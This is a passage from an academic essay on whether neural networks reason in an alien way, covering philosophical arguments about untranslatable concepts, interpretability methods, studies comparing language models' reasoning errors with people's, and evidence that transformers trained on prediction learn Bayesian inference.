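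Fazi's account of hallucinations fits a model that has only learned to predict text better than it fits a chatbot. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that training on truthful answers makes truth a standard for a model's internal states, a chatbot that invents a citation fails by its own standard as well as ours. Fazi also holds that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true as long as they cohere with its internal representations. But those representations produce all of its outputs, so it is hard to see which output could count as false. If none could, saying that the model reasons well by this standard would mean nothing.

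Her point about translation is a more convincing reply to Davidson. Children learn their first language without translating it into anything, so understanding cannot always depend on translation. But if people could learn a machine's concepts as children learn words, those concepts would not be permanently beyond them.

### The people behind the machine

Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, reject the picture of an alien mind for political as well as technical reasons. They argue that it hides the workers who make AI systems possible and the companies that profit from them. They instead compare machine learning to a telescope, because it lets people find patterns in more data than they could examine unaided but also distorts, as any lens does.

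ImageNet is their main example. This collection of 14 million labelled images became the standard test for image recognition, and a neural network's victory in its 2012 competition began the current boom. Its creators downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr, took the categories from a database called WordNet, and paid online workers a few cents per task to label the pictures. One of the categories for pictures of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person", so a network that sorts faces this way has learned to do so from people.

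Human data can also explain concepts that look bizarre. When Google engineers adapted an image classifier to generate pictures, its dumbbells always had a human arm attached. The arms probably appeared because photographs of dumbbells tend to show somebody lifting them, but someone who knew nothing about the training data might suspect an alien idea of what a dumbbell is.

But a network trained on human data does not necessarily learn human concepts. Pasquinelli and Joler themselves mention a doctored image of a turtle that looks harmless to people but that a network classified as a rifle. People supplied both labels, yet the network was evidently not telling turtles from rifles in the way that people do. The critique is also weaker when applied to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without using human games, although people invented Go and wrote the program. The critique is mainly useful as a reminder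 to check the data before attributing a strange output to an alien form of reasoning.

### Beings with a different logic

In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Some of his contemporaries believed that logic describes how people happen to think, so they could say only that these beings have their laws and we have ours. Frege would have said that the beings suffered from a previously unknown type of madness. In his view, the laws of logic are laws of truth and apply to any thinker, whatever it is made of. A being that accepts both that it is raining and that it is not has therefore made a mistake.

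On Frege's view, a network with an alien logic would be irrational in a distinct way. Davidson's argument suggests that we might never be able to identify such a network. Suppose someone tells a network that if the alarm is ringing, there is a fire. Whenever it then learns that there is a fire, it concludes that the alarm is ringing. Either it is reasoning badly, or it uses "if" to mean "if and only if", in which case the inference is valid. W. V. Quine, whose work influenced Davidson, thought that people who seem to reject a basic law of logic have usually just changed the meaning of a word.

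In *On being "Other-minded"*, Medina objects to ruling out logical aliens in advance. He thinks Davidson's approach distorts communication because it is biased towards thought and objective truth. His alternative, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, ties intelligibility to action and social context.

One of Wittgenstein's examples suggests why action might matter. He imagined people who sell firewood by the area of ground the pile covers, whatever its height. If someone spreads a pile out, they say there is now more wood and charge more for it. Perhaps by "more wood" they mean "wood that covers more ground", but then it is puzzling that they pay extra for it. An interpreter who only matches their sentences with facts may not be able to explain this. Someone who lived and traded with them might come to understand why they do it, but it is hard to know without trying.

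Medina's position offers limited support for the view that neural networks have a distinct rationality. It leaves room for logical aliens, but it sets no limit in advance on what people could come to understand, so it does not show that a machine's reasoning could remain beyond them forever. Fazi describes neural networks' models as logical because they consist of mathematical calculations, and considers them strange because people cannot at present express them. She does not claim that the networks are logical aliens. A different logic can still be comprehensible. Mathematicians have devised logics without some familiar laws, such as the law that every statement is either true or false, and they understand these logics well.

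### Concepts that no word expresses

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and much else into a data-mining system. It identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also fit none of our categories, such as disease or violence, so that no combination of human words describes it.

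However strange this concept is, it plays an ordinary logical role. The system sorts things by whether they have the factor, much as a doctor sorts patients by whether they are infected. Cappelen and Dever use the word "gloobish" for such a concept. If lifespans are falling in every gloobish town, and Lyon is gloobish, then lifespans are falling in Lyon. Anyone can check that inference without knowing what "gloobish" means. Davidson's argument does not exclude such a concept, because it allows for local failures of translation against a background of agreement.

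Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with concepts like this. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a human concept that is close enough. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing it, for example, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will usually understand well enough. The second, integration, is for people to acquire the concept themselves. Stipulating that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes" would not achieve this, just as someone who knows no Greek would not learn a concept by defining a word as whatever a certain Greek sentence means. Integration requires people to stand in the right relation to the system's use of the concept, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what that relation would be. It does not seem hopeless, though, since chess grandmasters have already learned some concepts that researchers extracted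 from a neural network.

A harder case is a system that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. Over time it might combine distances, dates and political relations in a single diagram, until nothing on the map worked like a name or a description. Radical interpretation might fail here because it relies on attributing beliefs and desires, and Cappelen and Dever think an AI system might have neither.

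They also recognise that this freedom has limits. Someone who insists that the position of the quartz crystals in her pet rock means that it is snowing must explain why crystals should mean anything at all. A defender of the incomprehensible map must explain the same about the map. It would help if vehicles that steered by the map kept arriving at the right place, but then people would be judging it by a standard they already accept.

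Unfamiliar concepts could still lead to different standards of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Suppose that lifespans have fallen in every gloobish town so far, and that all of these towns, and no others, have an oil refinery. A new town is gloobish but has no refinery. The system predicts that lifespans will fall there, and epidemiologists who blame refineries predict that they will not. Both predictions fit the data, and neither breaks a rule of logic. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that for any set of observations, someone can invent concepts that support conflicting predictions. Good induction therefore depends partly on which concepts one uses.

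This seems the most promising route to a distinct rationality in the strong sense, because the same evidence would support different conclusions for a network and for a person without either making a logical mistake. But it falls short of that because the two start with different expectations yet agree on what makes a prediction right. The new town's death records will eventually favour one prediction over the other, and both sides should accept the result.

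### Not yet understood, or never?

Machine learning has already changed what some scientists want from a model. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Traditional statisticians want to understand how nature produces the data, while people who work with algorithms mainly want accurate predictions. Fazi takes this to mean that machine learning leaves the black box of nature unexplained and builds another one next to it.

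However, people have built useful machines before without understanding why they worked. Pasquinelli and Joler point out that engineers built working steam engines before anyone discovered the laws of thermodynamics that explain them. Physicists later worked out those laws, so the long period of ignorance did not mean that steam engines were beyond human understanding.

Human expertise is often opaque too, even to the expert. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. Her judgement is not alien to her, so a judgement that nobody can explain is not necessarily alien. Reasoning can also be too long for people to follow without being strange, as when a mathematical proof has too many steps for anyone to read but every step is elementary.

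### Does looking inside weaken Davidson's argument?

Davidson's interpreter knows only how a speaker behaves. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts this interpreter with one that David Lewis proposed in 1974, who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Nobody knows that much about a real person, but researchers can record nearly all the relevant computational facts about a neural network, including its weights, activations and training history.

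Chalmers proposes that researchers use these facts for "thought logging", or keeping a running list of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the project to take decades.

Philosophers usually work out what an internal state stands for by looking at its causes and effects. If a pattern of activity appears whenever a network receives a picture of a cat, and strengthening the pattern makes the network write about cats, then the pattern probably stands for cats.

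The same method could reveal a concept that people lack. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside the data-mining system that appears for certain patients, birds and weather systems, and the system's excellent predictions become poor when they suppress it. They would then have good evidence that the pattern stands for something and that the system relies on it, even though they could not translate it. This weakens Davidson's second premise, because people could have reason to think a system was reasoning with a concept before they could interpret that concept. Chalmers allows that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that no human language can express.

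Davidson's third premise still holds in a weaker form. Chalmers thinks that any system with beliefs and desires must tend to do what it believes will satisfy its desires, because this is part of having beliefs and desires. If investigators found no such tendency in a system, they could describe its calculations in full and still have no reason to call them reasoning. But they could recognise reasoning without finding human concepts or methods. For instance, some networks represent numbers as positions around a circle, and researchers recognised this as a way of doing arithmetic because the answers are correct.

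Present methods are better at finding familiar concepts than alien ones. To train a probe, researchers have to choose a statement and know in which cases it is true, so they could not build a probe for "gloobish" unless they already had the concept. A more open-ended method uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate a model's activity into many simpler units. Chalmers describes a 2024 study that did this for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units. Just under half seemed to have an interpretation, which Claude itself supplied. Some of the others might represent concepts that people lack, but they might also be noise or by-products of the method. To tell which, researchers would have to show that changing one of these units consistently affects the model's answers, and that the unit makes those answers better.

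## Do language models make the same reasoning errors as people?

Researchers can also learn how a network reasons by studying its mistakes, without looking inside it. Every sound method leads to the same correct answer, but different methods tend to go wrong in different ways. Suppose two pupils work out 17 × 24 and both answer 408. One may have used long multiplication while the other worked out 17 × 25 and subtracted 17, and the answer doesn't show which method each pupil used. If both answer 102 instead, they probably both used long multiplication and made the same mistake, adding 17 × 4 and 17 × 2 and forgetting that the 2 stands for 20.

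If language models make the same mistakes as people on the same problems, that supports the claim that they model human thought, although they may have copied the mistakes from human text in their training data. Different mistakes would suggest a different procedure, though not a different standard of reasoning.

### One argument with two conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. This one is invalid. In a town where all three students read, the only people who write essays could be two of the seven other readers. Both premises would then be true, but the conclusion would be false.

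The argument "All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors" has the same form but different subject matter. If the two essay writers are professors instead, the same town shows that this argument is also invalid. Yet Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people are much less likely to accept the second argument than the first. This is a content effect, a change in the accuracy of logical reasoning caused by how believable or familiar the subject matter is.

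In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, though this effect was weaker. But belief sometimes leads people to the right answer for a bad reason, as when someone rejects the argument about professors because its conclusion is absurd. To measure a content effect, researchers therefore compare problems where belief and logic lead to the same answer with problems where they conflict.

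### People and models on the same problems

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues first reported the effect in DeepMind's Chinchilla model in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022). They later tested four more models and recruited 625 people in Britain, then another 360 for the hardest task. They wrote new problems to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

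All five models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Chinchilla was right about 75% of the time when they agreed and 44% when they conflicted. The corresponding figures were 92% and 50% for Flan-PaLM 2, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and 85% and 27% for PaLM 2-M, a smaller Google model. Guessing would give 50%, so PaLM 2-M was evidently relying on belief in the conflicting cases, not just failing at the logic.

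People showed the same effect. Arguments that people often got wrong were also harder for the models, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for believability and validity. The models were also less confident on problems that people took longer to answer. The researchers measured confidence as the difference in probability between a model's top two answers.

The hardest task was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards must be turned over to check the rule that if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, but the 3 card can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Many more people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking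 alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, where the correct choices are beer and 16.

In this study, people did badly even with realistic rules. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Only the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did clearly better than guessing on problems with realistic rules, solving about 38% of them. They solved 16% of problems with arbitrary rules, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. The other participants solved roughly 12% of the realistic problems and 8% of the arbitrary ones. The large models generally did better than people, and they also benefited from realistic rules. In Dasgupta and colleagues' published statistical analysis, GPT-3.5 solved a typical realistic problem about 73% of the time and a typical arbitrary one about 11%.

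But the wrong answers were different. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, like D and 3. Models did this less often and more often chose a card like F, which is irrelevant because the rule doesn't apply to cards without a D. This is evidence against a shared procedure, but not very strong evidence, because the models' mistakes depended partly on how the researchers converted probabilities into choices. With a simpler method, the mistakes were sometimes more like people's.

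### Errors that appeared and then disappeared

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. They also used questions with a false assumption, similar to the old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah.)

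The smallest of OpenAI's models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger models more often gave the tempting wrong answers that people tend to give. ChatGPT, which came later, mostly avoided these errors, even when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) called the newer models "hyperrational" in an earlier version of the study, *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. If they were right, human-like error was a stage that models passed through as they became more accurate.

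Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found less resemblance. They gave seven models twelve classic problems, including Wason's, and asked each problem ten times. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time. But only about a fifth of its wrong answers showed the bias that the problem was designed to reveal, compared with about a third for GPT-3.5 and a fifth for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. Many of the other errors came from muddled reasoning. For example, in a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, Llama 2 stated that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that it made no difference. A model could also give very different answers when asked the same question again.

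These results are compatible if models make human-like errors mainly at an intermediate level of ability. Llama 2 resembled the small models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, which were too weak to make human mistakes, while GPT-4 made few mistakes of any kind. GPT-3.5, whose ability lay between theirs, made human-like errors most often. But most of its errors were still unlike people's, so this explanation is at best partial, and it may apply only to certain puzzles.

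### What newer models do

Puzzles with one tempting answer show little about how a reasoner gathers and combines evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied this with a game in which one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others turn red half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one. At first each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the unusual one. If button A turns red, Bayes' rule gives:

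P(A is the unusual button) = (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

If it turns green, the probability falls to about 0.06. The best strategy, which wins 67.8% of games, is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most probable.

Guiomar and colleagues tested models in 36 conditions on a game in which players press buttons and draw a conclusion from the results. The 46 people who played 100 games each won about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers separately measured the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Letting models reason at length reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from poor button choices by only 3 points. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people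 at choosing which buttons to press.

Longer reasoning does make the models' strategies more human-like, as Guiomar and colleagues say, but people already play close to the best strategy, so any player that improved at the game would become more like them. The differences are again more informative than the similarities. The models match people at using evidence but are worse at collecting it, which would be odd if both used the same procedure throughout.

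People also infer more than a sentence strictly says. Suppose Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he didn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, although Mary never said that mowing was the only way to earn it. But if she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and he isn't hungry, many people still conclude that there is pizza. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. People drew the first kind of conclusion 88% of the time and the second 57%.

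Models tended to apply one rule to every problem. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the classical logic of "if", under which Mary's statement lets you conclude nothing when the lawn isn't mown or John isn't hungry. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97% of problems like the lawn one but only 17% of those like the pizza one. Models trained specifically for reasoning did no better overall than the rest.

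GPT-5 gave the answers a logician would give, so it would be unfair to call them mistakes. The human answers are reasonable guesses about what a speaker means, even though logic does not guarantee them. The experiment therefore shows that people and most of the models differ, but as much in how they understand a speaker as in how they reason.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tests 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 papers. The experiments concern everyday judgements about causes, objects and other people. Many involve questions with no correct answer, such as how much to blame each of several people for an accident. The researchers measured agreement by squaring the correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer, so 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none.

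| Type of experiment | Best model's agreement with people | Agreement between two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models agreed with people more, though this improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and programming. This is consistent with the disappearance of human-like errors in ChatGPT. A better model becomes less like people on a puzzle with a correct answer that most people miss, but it will usually become more like them when human judgement is the only guide, as in judging blame or guessing what someone believes. Even the best models in the collection are still far from answering as people do.

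### Could models have copied the errors?

Models learn from text that contains human mistakes, along with many textbooks and articles about the classic tests. A model that answers the bat-and-ball problem correctly may only be repeating a solution from its training text, so new problems are a better test of its reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who found that small changes of wording could make GPT-3 much worse at such problems, probably because the originals were in its training data.

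A model can't have memorised the answer to a syllogism that nobody had written before, but it may still have picked up from people the general habit of judging arguments by their conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also suggest that models may rely on belief because it works. Most text describes things that are true or at least plausible, so a model that favours plausible continuations will predict it better. People also mostly meet plausible claims, and may have learned to rely on plausibility for a similar reason.

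The two explanations have different consequences for the modelling claim. If models picked up the bias by imitating people, they reproduce it without explaining why people have it. If people and models both adapted to a world in which plausible conclusions are usually right, the model helps to explain the human bias, even if the two reason quite differently. The distinction is not perfectly sharp because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, people also learn from one another and may have picked up some of their own bad habits by imitation.

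The errors on Wason's task are slight evidence against simple copying. Choosing the two cards that the rule mentions is a famous mistake in psychology, so a model that only imitated people should make it often, but the models made it less often than people did. However, articles that describe the mistake also explain the right answer, so a model could have learned either from them.

Some human-like errors may come from later training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions and please human raters could strengthen or introduce biases, including a tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable.

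A better test would control the training text, as Betz and Richardson did with their invented language. Researchers could train one model on text in which conclusions are usually true and nobody makes a logical mistake. They could train another on text with just as many valid arguments, but with true and false conclusions equally common. If only the first model showed a content effect, the effect could not have come from copying bad reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind and suggest training on roughly as much language as a person encounters.

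### An error can disappear while its cause remains

When a model stops making a mistake, it is tempting to conclude that it now reasons differently. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give a reason for caution. They tested ten models on syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises in traditional logic. Each model answered either immediately or after writing out a chain of thought. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

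| Argument | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98% | 100% |

Believability made an average difference of 35 points when answers were immediate (39 for valid arguments and about 31 for invalid ones). The average fell to less than 10 points with a chain of thought. In a newer model, Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to about 1.

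Bertolazzi and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity. They took the average activity when a model called an argument valid and subtracted the average when it called one invalid, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity that separates the two verdicts. They used the same method to find a direction separating statements the model called true from those it called false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, were much less similar to the one for validity. Pushing a model's activity in the direction for "true" could also make it call an invalid argument valid. So the models represented validity and truth in partly the same way.

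A chain of thought did not noticeably reduce this overlap, even though it removed most of the errors. The written steps seem to keep the confusion from affecting the answer without removing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activity only immediately before the final answer, so they can't say how the steps do this. Similarly, a person who has learned to be careful with the bat-and-ball problem may still think of 10 cents first.

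In 2026 SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing, included a task on judging syllogisms without being misled by their content. The scoring penalises systems for content effects as well as for errors (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that translates each argument into logical notation and gives it to a separate program that checks validity. A system like this can avoid content effects even if its language model would still show them when asked to judge the argument itself.

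The disappearance of intuitive errors from ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that it reasons less like people than GPT-3 did. It may have lost the tendency behind the errors or learned to override it, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

### Comparing machines with real people

People also reason better about familiar things than unfamiliar ones, so critics who say that a model with this pattern is not really reasoning would have to say the same of people. Lampinen and colleagues point out that even academic mathematicians have solved less than half of the arbitrary versions of Wason's task. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of double standard "anthropofabulation", which means judging a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability. That picture comes from introspection and tradition rather than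 from testing people.

Buckner takes the idea from research on animals, where some experimenters compared children sitting on a parent's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through plexiglass, and treated the difference in scores as a difference in intelligence. Buckner sees a similar problem in tests where image classifiers give confident labels to pictures that look meaningless to people. The classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. People were good at guessing which label a network would choose when Zhou and Firestone gave them a list too. The network's label may therefore indicate what a picture looks like, while a person says what it is. Buckner describes this as comparing a machine's quick impression with a human's considered judgement.

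The same mismatch can affect tests of reasoning. Researchers should compare a model limited to a one-word reply with people who have to answer at once, and a model that writes a chain of thought with people who have time and paper. A comparison can also easily assume an idealised human, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's scoring did. They counted every correct, well-reasoned answer as human-like, which made GPT-4 the most human-like model at 73%, even though psychologists use these problems because people so often get them wrong.

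A fair comparison between models and people requires both to answer the same problems under similar conditions. CogGym generates the web page for participants and the prompt for the model from one description of the experiment, so the instructions and possible answers match. The comparison by Morosi and colleagues was less even, because they sorted people's replies into true, false and undetermined, but models' replies only into true and false. In classical logic, "undetermined" is the correct answer to the problem about the unmown lawn.

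Identical conditions are not always fair, however. In Wason's task, people could click on one card and then change their minds, while a model had to name both cards in a single answer. Examples of wrong answers can help people understand a task but tend to make models worse, perhaps because a model continues the pattern. Researchers therefore have to vary the procedure and check that the result holds, as Lampinen and colleagues did by changing the instructions, adding examples and using different scoring methods.

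The comparison also depends on whether a model is supposed to resemble one person or a group. When one model is asked the same question ten times, its answers usually vary much less than those of ten people. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked models to predict how answers would be spread across a group. To find out whether people and models share a procedure, researchers need to compare their particular mistakes as well as their scores. A person and a model might each solve 40% of Wason's problems, but on the rest the person might keep choosing D and 3 while the model keeps choosing F and 7.

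## Does training on prediction produce rational inference?

One explanation of the content effect was that people and models have both adapted to a world where plausible claims are usually true. This is an example of rational analysis, which explains a system's behaviour as a good solution to the problem it faces. Psychologists developed it to explain people, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks. A language model's first problem is to predict text. If the best way to predict is to reason well from evidence, training on prediction should push a network towards rational inference.

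### Explaining behaviour by the problem behind it

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson set out a method in which a researcher specifies a system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation, works out the best solution, and compares it with what the system does. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduces this method with the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later. Given this behavior, we would expect them to have a good memory for places, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, relatives that rely less on buried seeds.

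Resource rationality accounts for a thinker's limits by subtracting the time and effort spent thinking from the value of the resulting decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points. A quick rule that is right 80% of the time and uses 1 point of effort is worth 7. A slow calculation that is right 95% of the time but uses 4 points is worth 5.5, so a rational thinker would use the quick rule and accept more mistakes.

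A researcher who is free to choose the goal, the environment and the constraints can make almost any behaviour look optimal. This problem is less serious with neural networks because programmers specify the training goal and, in small experiments, also generate all the data.

### Why predicting coin flips leads to Bayes' rule

Imagine a program that picks one of two coins with equal probability. The bent coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the fair coin with probability 0.5. The program then flips the chosen coin repeatedly, and a network has to predict each flip from the earlier ones. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives:

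P(bent coin) = (0.5 × 0.9²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.764

P(another head) = 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

Suppose the network is trained on 1,000 sequences, half from each coin, without any information about the two coins or Bayes' rule. About 405 of the bent coin's sequences and 125 of the fair coin's will start with two heads. The network has to give the same prediction for all 530 because their first two flips are identical. About 427 of them, or 81%, continue with a third head.

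The usual measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually came next. If the network gives heads a probability of q after two heads, its average loss is:

−0.81 × ln(q) − 0.19 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.52 if q is 0.7, 0.49 if q is 0.81, and 0.53 if q is 0.9. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so it pushes q towards 0.81 from either side. The Brier score, used earlier to measure the accuracy of credences, is also lowest at 0.81.

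Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that when a hidden factor, such as the choice of coin, generates the data, the prediction with the lowest average loss is always the Bayesian one. This makes the Bayesian prediction the target of training, but the proof does not show that any particular network will reach it.

A prediction of 0.81 also doesn't show that a network has a credence of 0.76 in the bent coin. The network could have learned a table of how often heads follows each number of heads and tails. It could also be certain that there is a single coin that lands heads 81% of the time. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) warn that different beliefs can produce identical predictions of this kind. The difference shows up in predictions about several flips. Someone who is unsure which of the two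 coins she has should give two more heads a probability of 0.68, while someone certain of the single coin should give it 0.65.

Aswadi and colleagues therefore let a network continue a sequence many times and record the proportion of heads in each completed sequence. In the two-coin example, this proportion should settle near 0.9 in about 76% of long continuations and near 0.5 in the rest. The researchers trained a transformer on coins with every possible bias and showed it 32 flips, of which 5 were heads. The proportions in its continuations closely matched the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.

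### Beliefs inside small networks

Suppose a source repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out where in the pattern she is. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows the next digit is random. If she sees 1 and then 0, either of those digits could be the random one, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. She should give 1 a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but in the second case the next digit will also tell her where she is, which she needs to know for later predictions. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of more than the probability of the next digit.

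Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this source to explain why they looked for complete beliefs inside small transformers. When a source has three hidden states, an observer's belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one such source, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found nearly the same fractal in a network's activity by using a linear formula to convert each set of 64 activations into a point in the triangle.

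The fractal emerged gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the cases also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. With another source, distances between the network's internal states had a squared correlation of 0.95 with distances between ideal beliefs, but only 0.31 with differences in the next prediction. The network had therefore kept the extra information that an ideal observer needs.

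Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used this information to update their beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, using transformers with only 4,051 adjustable numbers. The data are structured like a disease with two symptoms, each of which matches the disease's presence or absence with a given probability. If that probability is 0.8, two positive symptoms should raise the probability of the disease from 0.5 to 0.94, while one positive and one negative symptom should leave it at 0.5.

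The networks learned about three such diseases, but in training they never had to infer one of them from both symptoms. When they had to, they still performed much better than chance, though less accurately than for the other two. A table of memorised frequencies could not explain this result, because it would have no entry for the missing cases. When the researchers altered the internal belief, the networks' predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

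Training on prediction has this effect on only some kinds of network. Agarwal and colleagues tested networks on several tasks with far too many possibilities to memorise. In one, which required tracking a hidden state that keeps changing, a transformer's uncertainty came within a small fraction of a bit of the ideal. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, did poorly. When asked to recall which of 16 targets had appeared with a given cue, the transformer was always right, while the LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance.

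### Which coins does the network expect?

Bayes' rule requires a prior, meaning the credences a reasoner starts with, so two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different answers. After two heads, someone who knows about the bent and fair coins expects a third with probability 0.81, while someone who thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely expects it with probability 0.75.

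Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied which prior a transformer acquires. In one task, the network had to predict draws from an urn chosen at random from a set of imaginary urns, each with a different mixture of coloured balls. It could memorise, working out which of its training urns the draws probably came from, or generalise, treating any mixture as possible. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but networks trained on many urns generalised instead. With an intermediate number, they often generalised first and then switched to memorising.

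The explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising is more complex because the network has to store every urn, whereas one general rule covers them all. As training continues, the gain from memorising's greater accuracy accumulates and can eventually outweigh the added complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula with three adjustable numbers, which predicted the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without using their weights. This is a strong result for rational analysis because the same principle explains both when a network generalises and when it stops.

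However, optimality may not explain everything about the switch. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the connections inside small transformers trained on a similar task and found four circuits, each approximating a different Bayesian predictor. Which circuit a network ends up using depends partly on which one forms faster during training. It also depends on how many sources the network can store, which fits the resource-rational account better. These networks contain no single mechanism for Bayes' rule, even though each circuit behaves as if it were applying the rule.

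### Do large language models follow the same rule?

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Many researchers have interpreted this ability, called in-context learning, as Bayesian inference. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this interpretation on models including Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

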